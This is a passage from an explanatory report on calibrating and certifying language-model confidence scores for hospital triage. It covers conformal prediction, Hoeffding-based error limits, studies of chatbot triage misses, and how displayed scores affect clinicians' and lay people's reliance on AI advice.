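Reviewers also miss errors, sometimes because the displayed score has reassured them. If they catch a share c of the errors, a review prevents only that share of the expected loss, so the hospital should accept a label if c × (1 − p) × M < R. With c at 80% and a missed error counted as equal to ten reviews, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.875. The pooled score of 0.88 is now above the threshold. Accepting all 400 labels gives an expected loss equal to 480 reviews, compared with about 496 for reviewing them all, which includes about 96 for the errors reviewers miss. Using the two paths still gives a lower total, about 316.

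In practice some of the 400 labels would be "emergency". A wrong "emergency" label wastes a bed and delays other patients, but it rarely kills anyone. If the hospital judges this harm to be twice the burden of a review, staff should accept the label without review whenever p exceeds 0.50. The hospital also needs to measure accuracy separately for each label. If 200 of the 400 labels were "can wait" and contained 40 of the 48 errors, their accuracy would be 80%, compared with 88% overall.

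If staff have time for only 50 of the 400 reviews, they should choose the patients with the largest expected loss, (1 − p) × M. If every miss is equally serious, only the ranking of the scores matters. Reviewing 50 labels from memory would find about 16 errors, compared with six if staff picked the patients at random.

The accuracy figures are estimates. With 300 cases, an accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the guideline labels' true accuracy is very likely above the 90% that a ratio of ten requires. At a ratio of 15 the threshold is 93.3%, which falls within the margin of error, so the hospital's data aren't enough to tell whether the labels meet that threshold.

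### Risk and coverage

A hospital that can't agree on how heavily to weigh a miss can instead look at the error rates it could achieve. Coverage is the share of cases that staff accept without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the acceptance threshold falls. The curve for all 1,000 of the assistant's past cases has four points, with the top score split by path and every wrong label counted equally.

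| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Errors among accepted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30% | 5% |
| 0.72 | 70% | 18% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 24% |

Without the split, the curve would start at 40% coverage and 12% errors, so the hospital could not choose an error rate of 5%. Most of the useful information is at the left end of the curve, where staff accept only the highest scores. The AUROC averages over the whole range, so it can hide what happens there.

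The curve describes past cases, but the hospital wants a limit that will hold for future ones. Statisticians have developed two kinds of guarantee that seem to offer such a limit.

### Conformal prediction

To build the label sets for conformal prediction, the hospital first calculates 1 minus the probability that the assistant assigned to the correct label in each past case. If the assistant printed "can wait, 0.95" and was right, the value is 0.05. If it was wrong, the correct label had a probability of 0.05, so the value is 0.95.

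The hospital then sorts the 1,000 values from smallest to largest. For a 90% guarantee, it takes the 901st value, because 0.90 × 1,001 rounds up to 901. With the assistant's printed scores, this value is 0.80. The set for a new patient includes every label whose value is at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 0.20. A score of 0.95 therefore gives a set with one label, while scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give sets with both.

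The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label for at least 90% of new patients on average. This guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, but it requires the new and past cases to be exchangeable. Roughly, this means that the new cases differ from the past ones only by chance.

If a clinician reviews only the patients whose set contains both labels, the 90% target doesn't apply to the labels accepted without review. In the assistant's 1,000 past cases, 952 sets contain the correct label, which is above the target. These include all 600 sets with both labels, because a set that includes every possible answer can't be wrong. The other 400 sets have one label each, and 48 of those labels are wrong, so the error rate among accepted labels is 12%. Among accepted labels from memory, it is 33%.

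The hospital could calculate a separate cut-off for each path, which would give each path its own guarantee. This requires enough past cases on every path. Each guarantee would still cover all the sets on its path, rather than only the labels that staff accept.

### Certified error limits

A certified error limit applies directly to the accepted labels. The hospital fixes a threshold, counts the errors among the past labels that meet it, and adds a margin for bad luck. A simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality:

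true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (2n))

Here n is the number of accepted past cases and δ is the permitted chance that the limit is too low, often 0.05. The table shows the limit for the assistant's top-scored labels.

| Labels | Cases | Observed errors | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All top-scored | 400 | 12% | 18.1% |
| Guideline retrieved | 300 | 5% | 12.1% |
| Answered from memory | 100 | 33% | 45.2% |

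If the hospital certifies only the group as a whole, it can correctly report an error limit of 18.1% even though one in three labels from memory is wrong. The certificate limits the average error over the accepted cases, so the many accurate guideline labels offset the inaccurate ones from memory. If a new model version answers from memory more often, future cases will no longer resemble past ones and the certificate will no longer be valid.

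Strict limits need a lot of data. Even with the exact formula, which is sharper than Hoeffding's, a hospital needs 299 accepted cases without a single error to certify a limit of 1%, and almost 3,000 to certify a limit of 0.1%.

### Deferring lung nodules to a specialist model

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) applied the Hoeffding limit to a system that judges whether lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan, are malignant. The study used 955 nodules from a public collection. The language model stated its confidence after reading a one-sentence description of each nodule, without seeing the scans. Software had assembled the descriptions from radiologists' ratings of features such as margin and texture.

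Platt scaling converted the language model's confidence into a probability of malignancy. If the probability was at most 0.22 or at least 0.78, the system kept the language model's answer. It passed all other nodules to an image model trained for this task rather than to a clinician.

Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.085 to 0.042, but the Brier score barely changed, from 0.124 to 0.123. With the corrected probabilities, the language model decided 76.5% of the nodule cases without the image model. The combined system was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the image model alone and 83.0% for the best language model alone. The gain in accuracy is small, so the practical advantage is using the image model less often.

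The thresholds treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. The system accepts the answer "benign" even when the chance of malignancy is 22%. Under the cost rule, this makes sense only if a missed cancer costs less than about 4.5 reviews. A hospital would probably want to accept "benign" only when the chance of malignancy is much lower than 22%.

The researchers divided the nodules into five test groups of 191. The average error rate was 13.1%, and adding the Hoeffding margin of almost nine points gave a certified limit of 21.9%. In the worst group, the limit was 25.6%. These figures cover the whole system, including the nodules it passed on, so they don't put a limit on the error rate among the answers the language model kept.

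The certified limit is also somewhat too low. Hoeffding's formula requires a threshold chosen without looking at the test results, but Islam and colleagues chose theirs by comparing 51 thresholds on predictions for the same nodules. A standard correction for comparing 51 thresholds would raise the average limit to about 26.6%.

Another weakness is that the correct answers were radiologists' opinions, not laboratory results. The researchers also excluded nodules whose median rating was in the middle of the malignancy scale. Hospitals would most want to defer those nodules to a clinician, so excluding them may make both the error rate and the share of cases the language model could keep look better than they would in a clinic.

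### What labelled cases can certify

The Learn-then-Test method lets a hospital try many thresholds and still get a valid certificate. It requires stronger evidence for each threshold when more are tried, then keeps the lowest one that passes. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) used it in *Adapt or Calibrate?* to find out how many answers about medical images a hospital could accept without review. They tested nine confidence scores on five open models and three public question sets, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

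When the researchers skipped certification and chose the lowest threshold with at most 20% errors on past questions, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials. With certified thresholds, it exceeded 20% in one of 210. This is strong evidence against choosing a threshold from a risk-coverage curve without adding a margin.

But the certificates covered few answers. On questions about X-rays and other scans, the researchers could certify only 11.3% of answers at a 20% error limit with the best existing score, using 1,000 labelled questions and a single guarantee covering all five models. When they used half of those questions to retrain a classifier on the models' internal activity and the other half to certify it, the share rose to 37.6%. On pathology questions, they could certify no answers with existing scores and 11.4% by retraining with 2,500 labelled questions.

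At a 10% limit, neither approach gave a certificate for the five models together in the main comparisons, but some single models got one. One had a certificate for 26.9% of its answers about scans after retraining, and another for 21.6% without retraining. A hospital that uses one model would certify that model alone, so the single-model results are more relevant to it. At a 5% limit, nothing could be certified. By the cost rule, a 20% error rate is acceptable only if a wrong answer is less than five times as bad as a review, and a 10% rate is too high if a wrong answer is more than ten times as bad.

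Neither the AUROC nor the ECE predicted how many answers a score could certify. On one question set, two scores had almost the same AUROC, 0.627 and 0.625, but certified 2.1% and 7.1% of the answers. On another, the score with the lowest ECE certified fewer answers than two simple scores based on token probabilities. The number certified depends on how many errors remain among the answers with the very highest scores.

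The researchers also show that correlated cases can easily invalidate a guarantee. All five models answered the same questions, so a hard question could produce five errors at once. For one score, treating the answers as independent would have certified 26.9% of them instead of 6.0%, and the resulting threshold failed, with an average error of 20.9% on new questions. A hospital could make the same mistake by treating several visits by one patient as independent.

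Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected use of the image. Replacing the image with a blank one eliminated 61% of the correct answers, so the models usually relied on it. But some answers stayed the same even with three unrelated photographs in its place. These answers were correct less often, and a good score would have averaged about 1.7 points lower for them. Only the score produced by asking the model whether its own answer was true was significantly lower, by 1.4 points. None of the trained classifiers gave these answers lower confidence, even after retraining.

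The expected drop was small, so this failure had little effect on the overall error rate. It would matter more in a hospital where the wrong scan sometimes ends up in a patient's file. An answer that ignores the scan could then pass the threshold, and the certificate would not show it.

### The ChatGPT Health test

A threshold protects patients only if missed emergencies tend to have low scores. The best-known test of a consumer triage tool gives some reason to doubt that they do. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026, within days of its launch. They wrote 60 case descriptions by preparing two versions of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values. They collected 960 responses by varying the patient's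 race and gender, whether a relative or friend played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

The tool assigned each case one of four levels: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. It gave 52% of the emergencies too low a level. In one case, a patient with asthma was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times. The tool's output described the patient's carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating as well" but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In another, the output identified early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but included the same recommendation.

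The 52% represents 33 misses in 64 responses to only four case descriptions, which covered asthma and ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the misses. In a later check with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. It may therefore do well when an emergency is obvious and poorly when the danger lies in how the illness is developing, but two conditions are too few to establish that.

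This headline result concerns the tool's recommendations, not its confidence scores. The researchers also asked the tool for a confidence from 0 to 100%, and they reported the results in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) after a reviewer's question. Average confidence was 79.3% for correct recommendations and 76.1% for wrong ones. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, the AUROC would be about 0.61. Reviewing every recommendation with a confidence below 90% would have sent most of the correct ones to review along with the wrong ones.

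The researchers call the score uninformative because it did not predict which of the 16 responses to the same case were correct. That test is stricter than triage requires. A nurse has to choose between different patients, so a score that is lower for harder cases could still help her. But a difference of only three points would not help much.

A check of average calibration would not have exposed the problem either. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ChatGPT Health's published answers to 78 case descriptions, including the later ones. The tool was right 84.6% of the time, and its average confidence was only 2.7 points lower. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, had a smaller gap of 1.6 points, yet it gave 12.8% of the cases too low a triage level, compared with 5.1% for ChatGPT Health.

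### Replies and criticism

OpenAI welcomed research on AI in health care but objected that the test did not reflect normal use. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation based on one message. The test prompt did require the tool to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask a question first. The tool was available to a limited number of users, and OpenAI was still improving it.

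In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of answer format by giving the study's 60 basic case descriptions to six other recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency descriptions, how often the models chose too low a triage level depended strongly on the format.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies given too low a level |
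|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Many free-text answers gave conditional advice. For the patient with ketoacidosis but no test results, the models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, graded the free-text answers and usually converted this advice into the level "24 to 48 hours", which counted as a miss. A physician who reviewed two of the answers to these emergency cases considered both safe.

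Free text looked better in a separate experiment with a differently written asthma case, where three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in at most six of 25 when they had to choose a letter. A hospital that calculates the harm from missed emergencies should therefore decide beforehand how to classify conditional advice, and test the assistant in the format staff will see.

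These results weaken the claim that current models miss half of all emergencies, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the tool itself because it was unavailable in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies when no variations were added, so much of the 52% miss rate came from the variations. The asthma label is also disputable because their physician did not agree that the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. The original researchers plan to test updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

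### Missed emergencies with high confidence

A larger test of psychiatric triage shows more directly how a confidence threshold can fail. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 written cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%). Across all cases, they chose the wrong level 786 times, and 763 of those choices were too urgent.

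The chatbots also rated their confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. If staff had reviewed every response with a lower rating, they would have checked about 70 responses and found none of the missed emergencies. Recalibration couldn't have helped, because it would have given nearly all the responses the same new score.

The explanations contained more useful information than the ratings. In the missed cases, the chatbots often correctly described the patient as deteriorating badly or no longer able to stay safe, but recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours because the patient had no active suicidal intent or had not become violent. ChatGPT Health's answers about asthma similarly mentioned the warning sign in the explanation but gave a reassuring recommendation.

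A hospital could send a case labeled "can wait" to a clinician whenever the explanation mentions a danger on an agreed list, whatever the score. For the 61-year-old man, the words "heart attack" might trigger a review even at a score of 95%. The rule would also flag many cases where the explanation mentions a heart attack only to rule it out, so the hospital would have to test the rule on its own past cases, counting the extra reviews and the errors they uncover.

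## How a displayed score changes clinicians' decisions

The cost rule for accepting labels treats the share of errors that reviewers catch as fixed, but that share may depend on the score they see. Suppose staff at the invented hospital review all 400 of the assistant's top-scored labels, 48 of which are wrong. If they catch 80% of the errors when the screen shows no score, they miss about 10. If they are so reassured by a displayed score of 95% that they catch only 40%, they miss about 29. These catch rates are also invented, but experiments show that displayed scores can change people's decisions in this way.

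### How a number changes a review

A triage nurse has little time to question a label. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a study from China, reports that gathering a patient's information and assigning a level takes three to five minutes. If the screen shows 95% for the 61-year-old man with discomfort after dinner, the nurse will probably ask him fewer questions than if it shows 60%. This is a sensible use of her time if the scores are accurate, but if 95% is too high, she will look least closely at labels that are wrong more often than she thinks.

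A score that is too high encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. If the score is too low, staff are more likely to reject correct labels and rely on their own worse judgement. The hospital counts on the nurse's review to catch the assistant's mistakes, so a miscalibrated score weakens the main protection against them.

A displayed score can also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference is small, but it suggests that a nurse's stated confidence is not a fully independent check.

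### Lay people and misleading scores

Most experiments that vary the displayed confidence use lay people. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 adults solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants first chose one of five answers on their own. They then saw advice from a supposed AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right for ten of the puzzles, or 50%, while pilot participants working alone solved about 26%.

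The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On the eight puzzles with calibrated advice, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it. On seven other puzzles, the advice was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The advice on the remaining five puzzles had medium confidence.

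Fregosi and colleagues also calculated an index for each kind of error, where 1 means the harmful reaction was as common as the helpful one. For automation bias, the index was 0.14 with calibrated advice and 0.46 with miscalibrated advice. For keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice, it was 0.54 and 6.29, respectively. Participants with a correct first answer therefore usually resisted wrong advice, even when it had a high label, but those with a wrong first answer mostly ignored correct advice if it had a low label.

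This experiment uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense, to mean that the label is high whenever the advice is right and low whenever it is wrong. Such a label has perfect discrimination, so the 20-point gain is closer to the benefit of an ideal score than to what the hospital could gain by recalibrating an assistant with an AUROC of 0.66. Some of the gain may also come from differences between the puzzles, because every participant got the same advice on the same puzzle and the puzzles with calibrated labels may have been easier.

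Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to testing calibration in the usual sense. They asked 126 people to recognise cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average confidence | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
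|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Participants lost at least about 40% of the benefit when scores were ten points too high or too low. The invented assistant's scores are six points too high on average, so errors of ten points are not unrealistically large. Scores that were too low did about as much harm as scores that were too high, which is a reason against making scores deliberately cautious, at least when people see them.

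Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that its scores were too low. Most thought the confidence was about right.

Showing a probability doesn't always change decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of a set of visual puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with various forms of AI support. Adding predicted probabilities or explanations to the AI's answer made no significant difference. The participants could solve few of the puzzles alone, so they may not have been able to improve on an answer shown with a low probability. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that supports this explanation. Confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model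 but did not by themselves improve joint decisions, which also depended on whether the person had knowledge the model lacked. A triage nurse can see the patient's colour and hear his breathing, so she may make better use of a low score.

### When exaggerated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that people sometimes made more accurate decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. A likely reason is that people often give good advice too little weight, and the overstated confidence leads them to give it more.

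Nizri and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks. It holds that people perceive high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. The perceived probability for a displayed probability p is:

perceived probability = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1 ÷ γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value other researchers estimated for people in the United States, a displayed 95% feels like 86% and a displayed 88% feels like 76%. If nurses perceived scores this way, the assistant's original score of 95% would give them almost the right impression of labels that are correct 88% of the time. The recalibrated score of 88% would make them too sceptical, and the hospital would have to display about 96% to make the score feel like 88%.

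Nizri and colleagues tested such a correction by asking lay people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain, and to approve a loan given a predicted chance of repayment. In both tasks, decisions correlated most strongly with predictions when the probabilities were calibrated and then corrected for perception. Calibration alone did not bring decisions closer to the predictions. Participants did not report more trust in any version.

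That correlation measures how closely people followed the forecast, not how good their decisions were. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, an exaggeration of ten points reduced the benefit of the advice, so the effect depends on the task. Exaggeration is also hard to justify in triage because it would make the wrong labels the assistant gives from memory more persuasive. A nurse who learned that 96% meant 88% would also have good reason to distrust every other number on the screen.

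### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Physicians can also follow wrong advice, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

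Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice included errors averaged 73.3%, and those whose advice was error-free averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting ChatGPT was voluntary and that about 70% of participants did so.

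The effect on the altered cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because both groups received correct advice on the other three. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap on the altered cases was about 23 points. That gap includes the help one group got from correct advice, and the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than they would have done alone. The trial did not test confidence scores.

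In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce the harm. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

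The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The benchmark figure may have made them more careful in general, or the traffic light may have drawn their attention to the recommendations that were incorrect. A trial with four groups (neither cue, each cue alone, and both) could distinguish these explanations.

The trial also doesn't show whether a model's own confidence would help, since other models rated ChatGPT's advice. In the psychiatric triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, chatbots reported high confidence in their answers on all 23 emergencies they missed, so a traffic light based on those ratings would have been green for all of them. Ratings from other models may also work less well in practice than in the trial, because the trial's researchers inserted the errors on purpose, whereas several models may make the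 same naturally occurring mistake and rate it highly.

There is little direct evidence on how clinicians react to confidence scores. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of breast cancer screening in which high AI confidence increased clinicians' trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Low AI confidence reduced their trust and slowed decisions.

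In Yu and colleagues' own results, the decisions reported as clinician overrides were made by a formula, not by clinicians. The reported override rate was 99.3% for diagnoses with confidence scores of 70–79% and 1.7% for those with scores of 90–99%. The formula gave heavy weight to the confidence score, so this pattern follows largely from the formula and is much weaker evidence than it looks.

In a small test in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, even though they could see the model's uncertainty. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so the display was misleading in those cases. No group judged the classifications without seeing uncertainty scores, so the result doesn't show whether the scores helped.

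### Clinicians who ignore correct advice

Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web-based experiment with dermatologists, doctors whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

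*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used the same two measures and found much greater reliance. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 correct ones.

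| Group of decisions | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Web-based experiment | 10% | 86% |
| Chanda and colleagues, all decisions | 64% | 65% |
| At least one source seemed to support the answer | 77% | 35% |
| No source seemed to support the answer | 34% | 92% |

Physicians seem to have used citations like a confidence score, as a sign that the model's answer was reliable. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more willing to judge that a source supported it.

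The two experiments used different systems and questions, so it's unclear why reliance differed so much. But the results show that a hospital can't assume its staff will trust the assistant too much. If staff already reject most correct labels, a display full of warnings could make the assistant nearly useless.

### Learning to correct a biased score

People might learn from experience that when an AI reports 95% confidence, it is right only 88% of the time. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether lay people can do this. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. The AI was supposedly identifying which colour of moving dots was more numerous, but the numbers were equal, so participants could judge its answers only by the confidence score.

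Participants judged an overconfident AI's answers correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end. They did about equally well when the AI's confidence scores were too low.

Li and Steyvers model this learning with the same formula as Platt scaling, as if participants adjusted its two numbers after each result. According to their model, participants initially took a displayed 50% from the overconfident AI to mean a 65% chance that the AI was right, and by the end they took it to mean about 13%.

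The experiment made learning unusually easy, because an ideal observer could have used the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence usually meant a wrong answer, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Li and Steyvers also warn that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder.

Noticing a bias doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions either. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback during a practice phase. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they lost trust in the AI's answers, which were still right 70% of the time, and rejected more correct advice. Their results did not improve significantly.

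Physicians had trouble learning from feedback in a different task. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or poorly responsive to a drug. The labels were meaningless because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

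Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly responsive" and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct value was 50 for both. In another experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, but participants still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly responsive" group and 47 for the others.

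These physicians were learning about a treatment, not a confidence score, and they had no other information about the patients or the AI, so it was reasonable to trust the label at first. But in this experiment, as in triage, acting on a label changes the evidence available for checking it. Physicians who rarely treated the "poorly responsive" patients had fewer chances to discover that the drug worked for those patients. Similarly, a nurse who sends patients to the waiting room without tests gets less evidence that some of them needed urgent care.

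Triage staff rarely get feedback as quickly or completely as participants in these experiments did. The hospital's definition of an emergency covers 72 hours, and the nurse may assess a hundred other patients in that time. If the 61-year-old man goes home and has a heart attack two days later, another hospital may treat him and she may never hear of it. She will usually find out sooner if a patient gets worse in the waiting room, but those patients are only some of the missed emergencies.

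Even with perfect feedback, chance makes a modest bias in the score hard for a nurse to detect. Among 50 labels scored 95%, she should expect two or three errors if the score is accurate and six if the true accuracy is 88%. In the second case, she will still see three or fewer about one time in seven. The hospital has results for 400 such labels and can correct the score in software, so it has no reason to rely on each nurse's memory.

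### Overall accuracy or accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends that clinical systems show how often the assistant is right for similar patients instead of its confidence score. It cites a study of 272 participants in which showing information about similar past cases improved decisions, but showing the system's overall accuracy did not.

The original report, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), describes a nonmedical experiment in which lay people used census data to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was right for 80% of these people, and all participants learned after each decision whether they were right.

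| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than participants without AI. This suggests that information about the individual case helps more than a general figure, but the evidence is modest. The group that saw overall accuracy and the group that saw accuracy for similar people differed by two points, which could easily be due to chance with about 50 people in each.

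Confidence had a higher average than accuracy for similar people, so the results do not show that accuracy for similar people is better. In the original experiment, information about similar cases made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong but confident, although *Beyond Confidence Scores* calls this information especially valuable in those cases. Compared with seeing only the prediction, the odds of following wrong but overconfident advice were about 1.9 times as high with accuracy for similar people and 2.8 times as high with confidence. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

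Showing either the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people made participants less likely to follow wrong answers when the number was below the AI's overall accuracy of 80%. In those cases, the odds of following the AI fell by about 45% with accuracy for similar people and 39% with confidence. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the numbers were misleading for half of them. In practice, the benefit would depend on how often a wrong answer comes with a low number.

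Prediction accuracy for similar people is a kind of confidence score. The researchers trained a decision tree to sort people into groups and displayed the share of correct predictions in each group. The hypothetical hospital does much the same when it separates labels based on a guideline from labels based on memory.

### What the screen should show

The experiments with lay people suggest showing a confidence score for each case, instead of the assistant's overall accuracy, and correcting the score's bias before anyone sees it. Deliberately setting scores too high or too low is risky, even though exaggeration can help in some tasks.

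There is less evidence from clinicians, and it supports different measures. In one trial, a general accuracy figure combined with ratings from other models improved physicians' reasoning. Sources that seem to support a wrong answer can make physicians less likely to resist it. None of the physician trials tested a calibrated score from the model that gave the advice. Expecting such a score to help triage nurses therefore means extrapolating from studies of lay people solving puzzles and guessing incomes.

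With that caution, the hospital could replace "can wait, 95%" with a short statement of the assistant's record. When the assistant gives a label its top score from memory, the screen might show "Can wait. No matching guideline found. 67 of 100 similar past labels were correct." The nurse would see a reason for doubt and the number of cases behind the figure. She would also see that the figure describes the label, so she would be less likely to mistake it for the patient's chance of having a disease. The screen has no room for the full definition of "correct", so the hospital should explain it in training.

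The hospital could also ask staff to record their own triage level before they see the assistant's label, so that it can count how often they adopt correct labels and reject wrong ones. This would not prevent automation bias, since the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still abandoned correct answers. The extra step takes time from an assessment that may last only three minutes, so the hospital might require it only for a sample of patients.

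A score can be useful even if staff never see it. The software can use it to select cases for a clinician's review, then show the reviewer only the patient's information so that a misleading 95% can't influence the reviewer's assessment. If the hospital finds that staff catch fewer wrong labels when the score is displayed, it should hide the score and use it only to select cases for review.

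## Validating the score locally, monitoring it and meeting the rules

The hospital has to test the score on its own patients, because a supplier's results may not hold there. This applies even if staff never see the score and the software only uses it to choose cases for review. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is not a language model and estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis rather than confidence in an answer. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone outside its developer had tested it adequately.

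### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 and poor calibration in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

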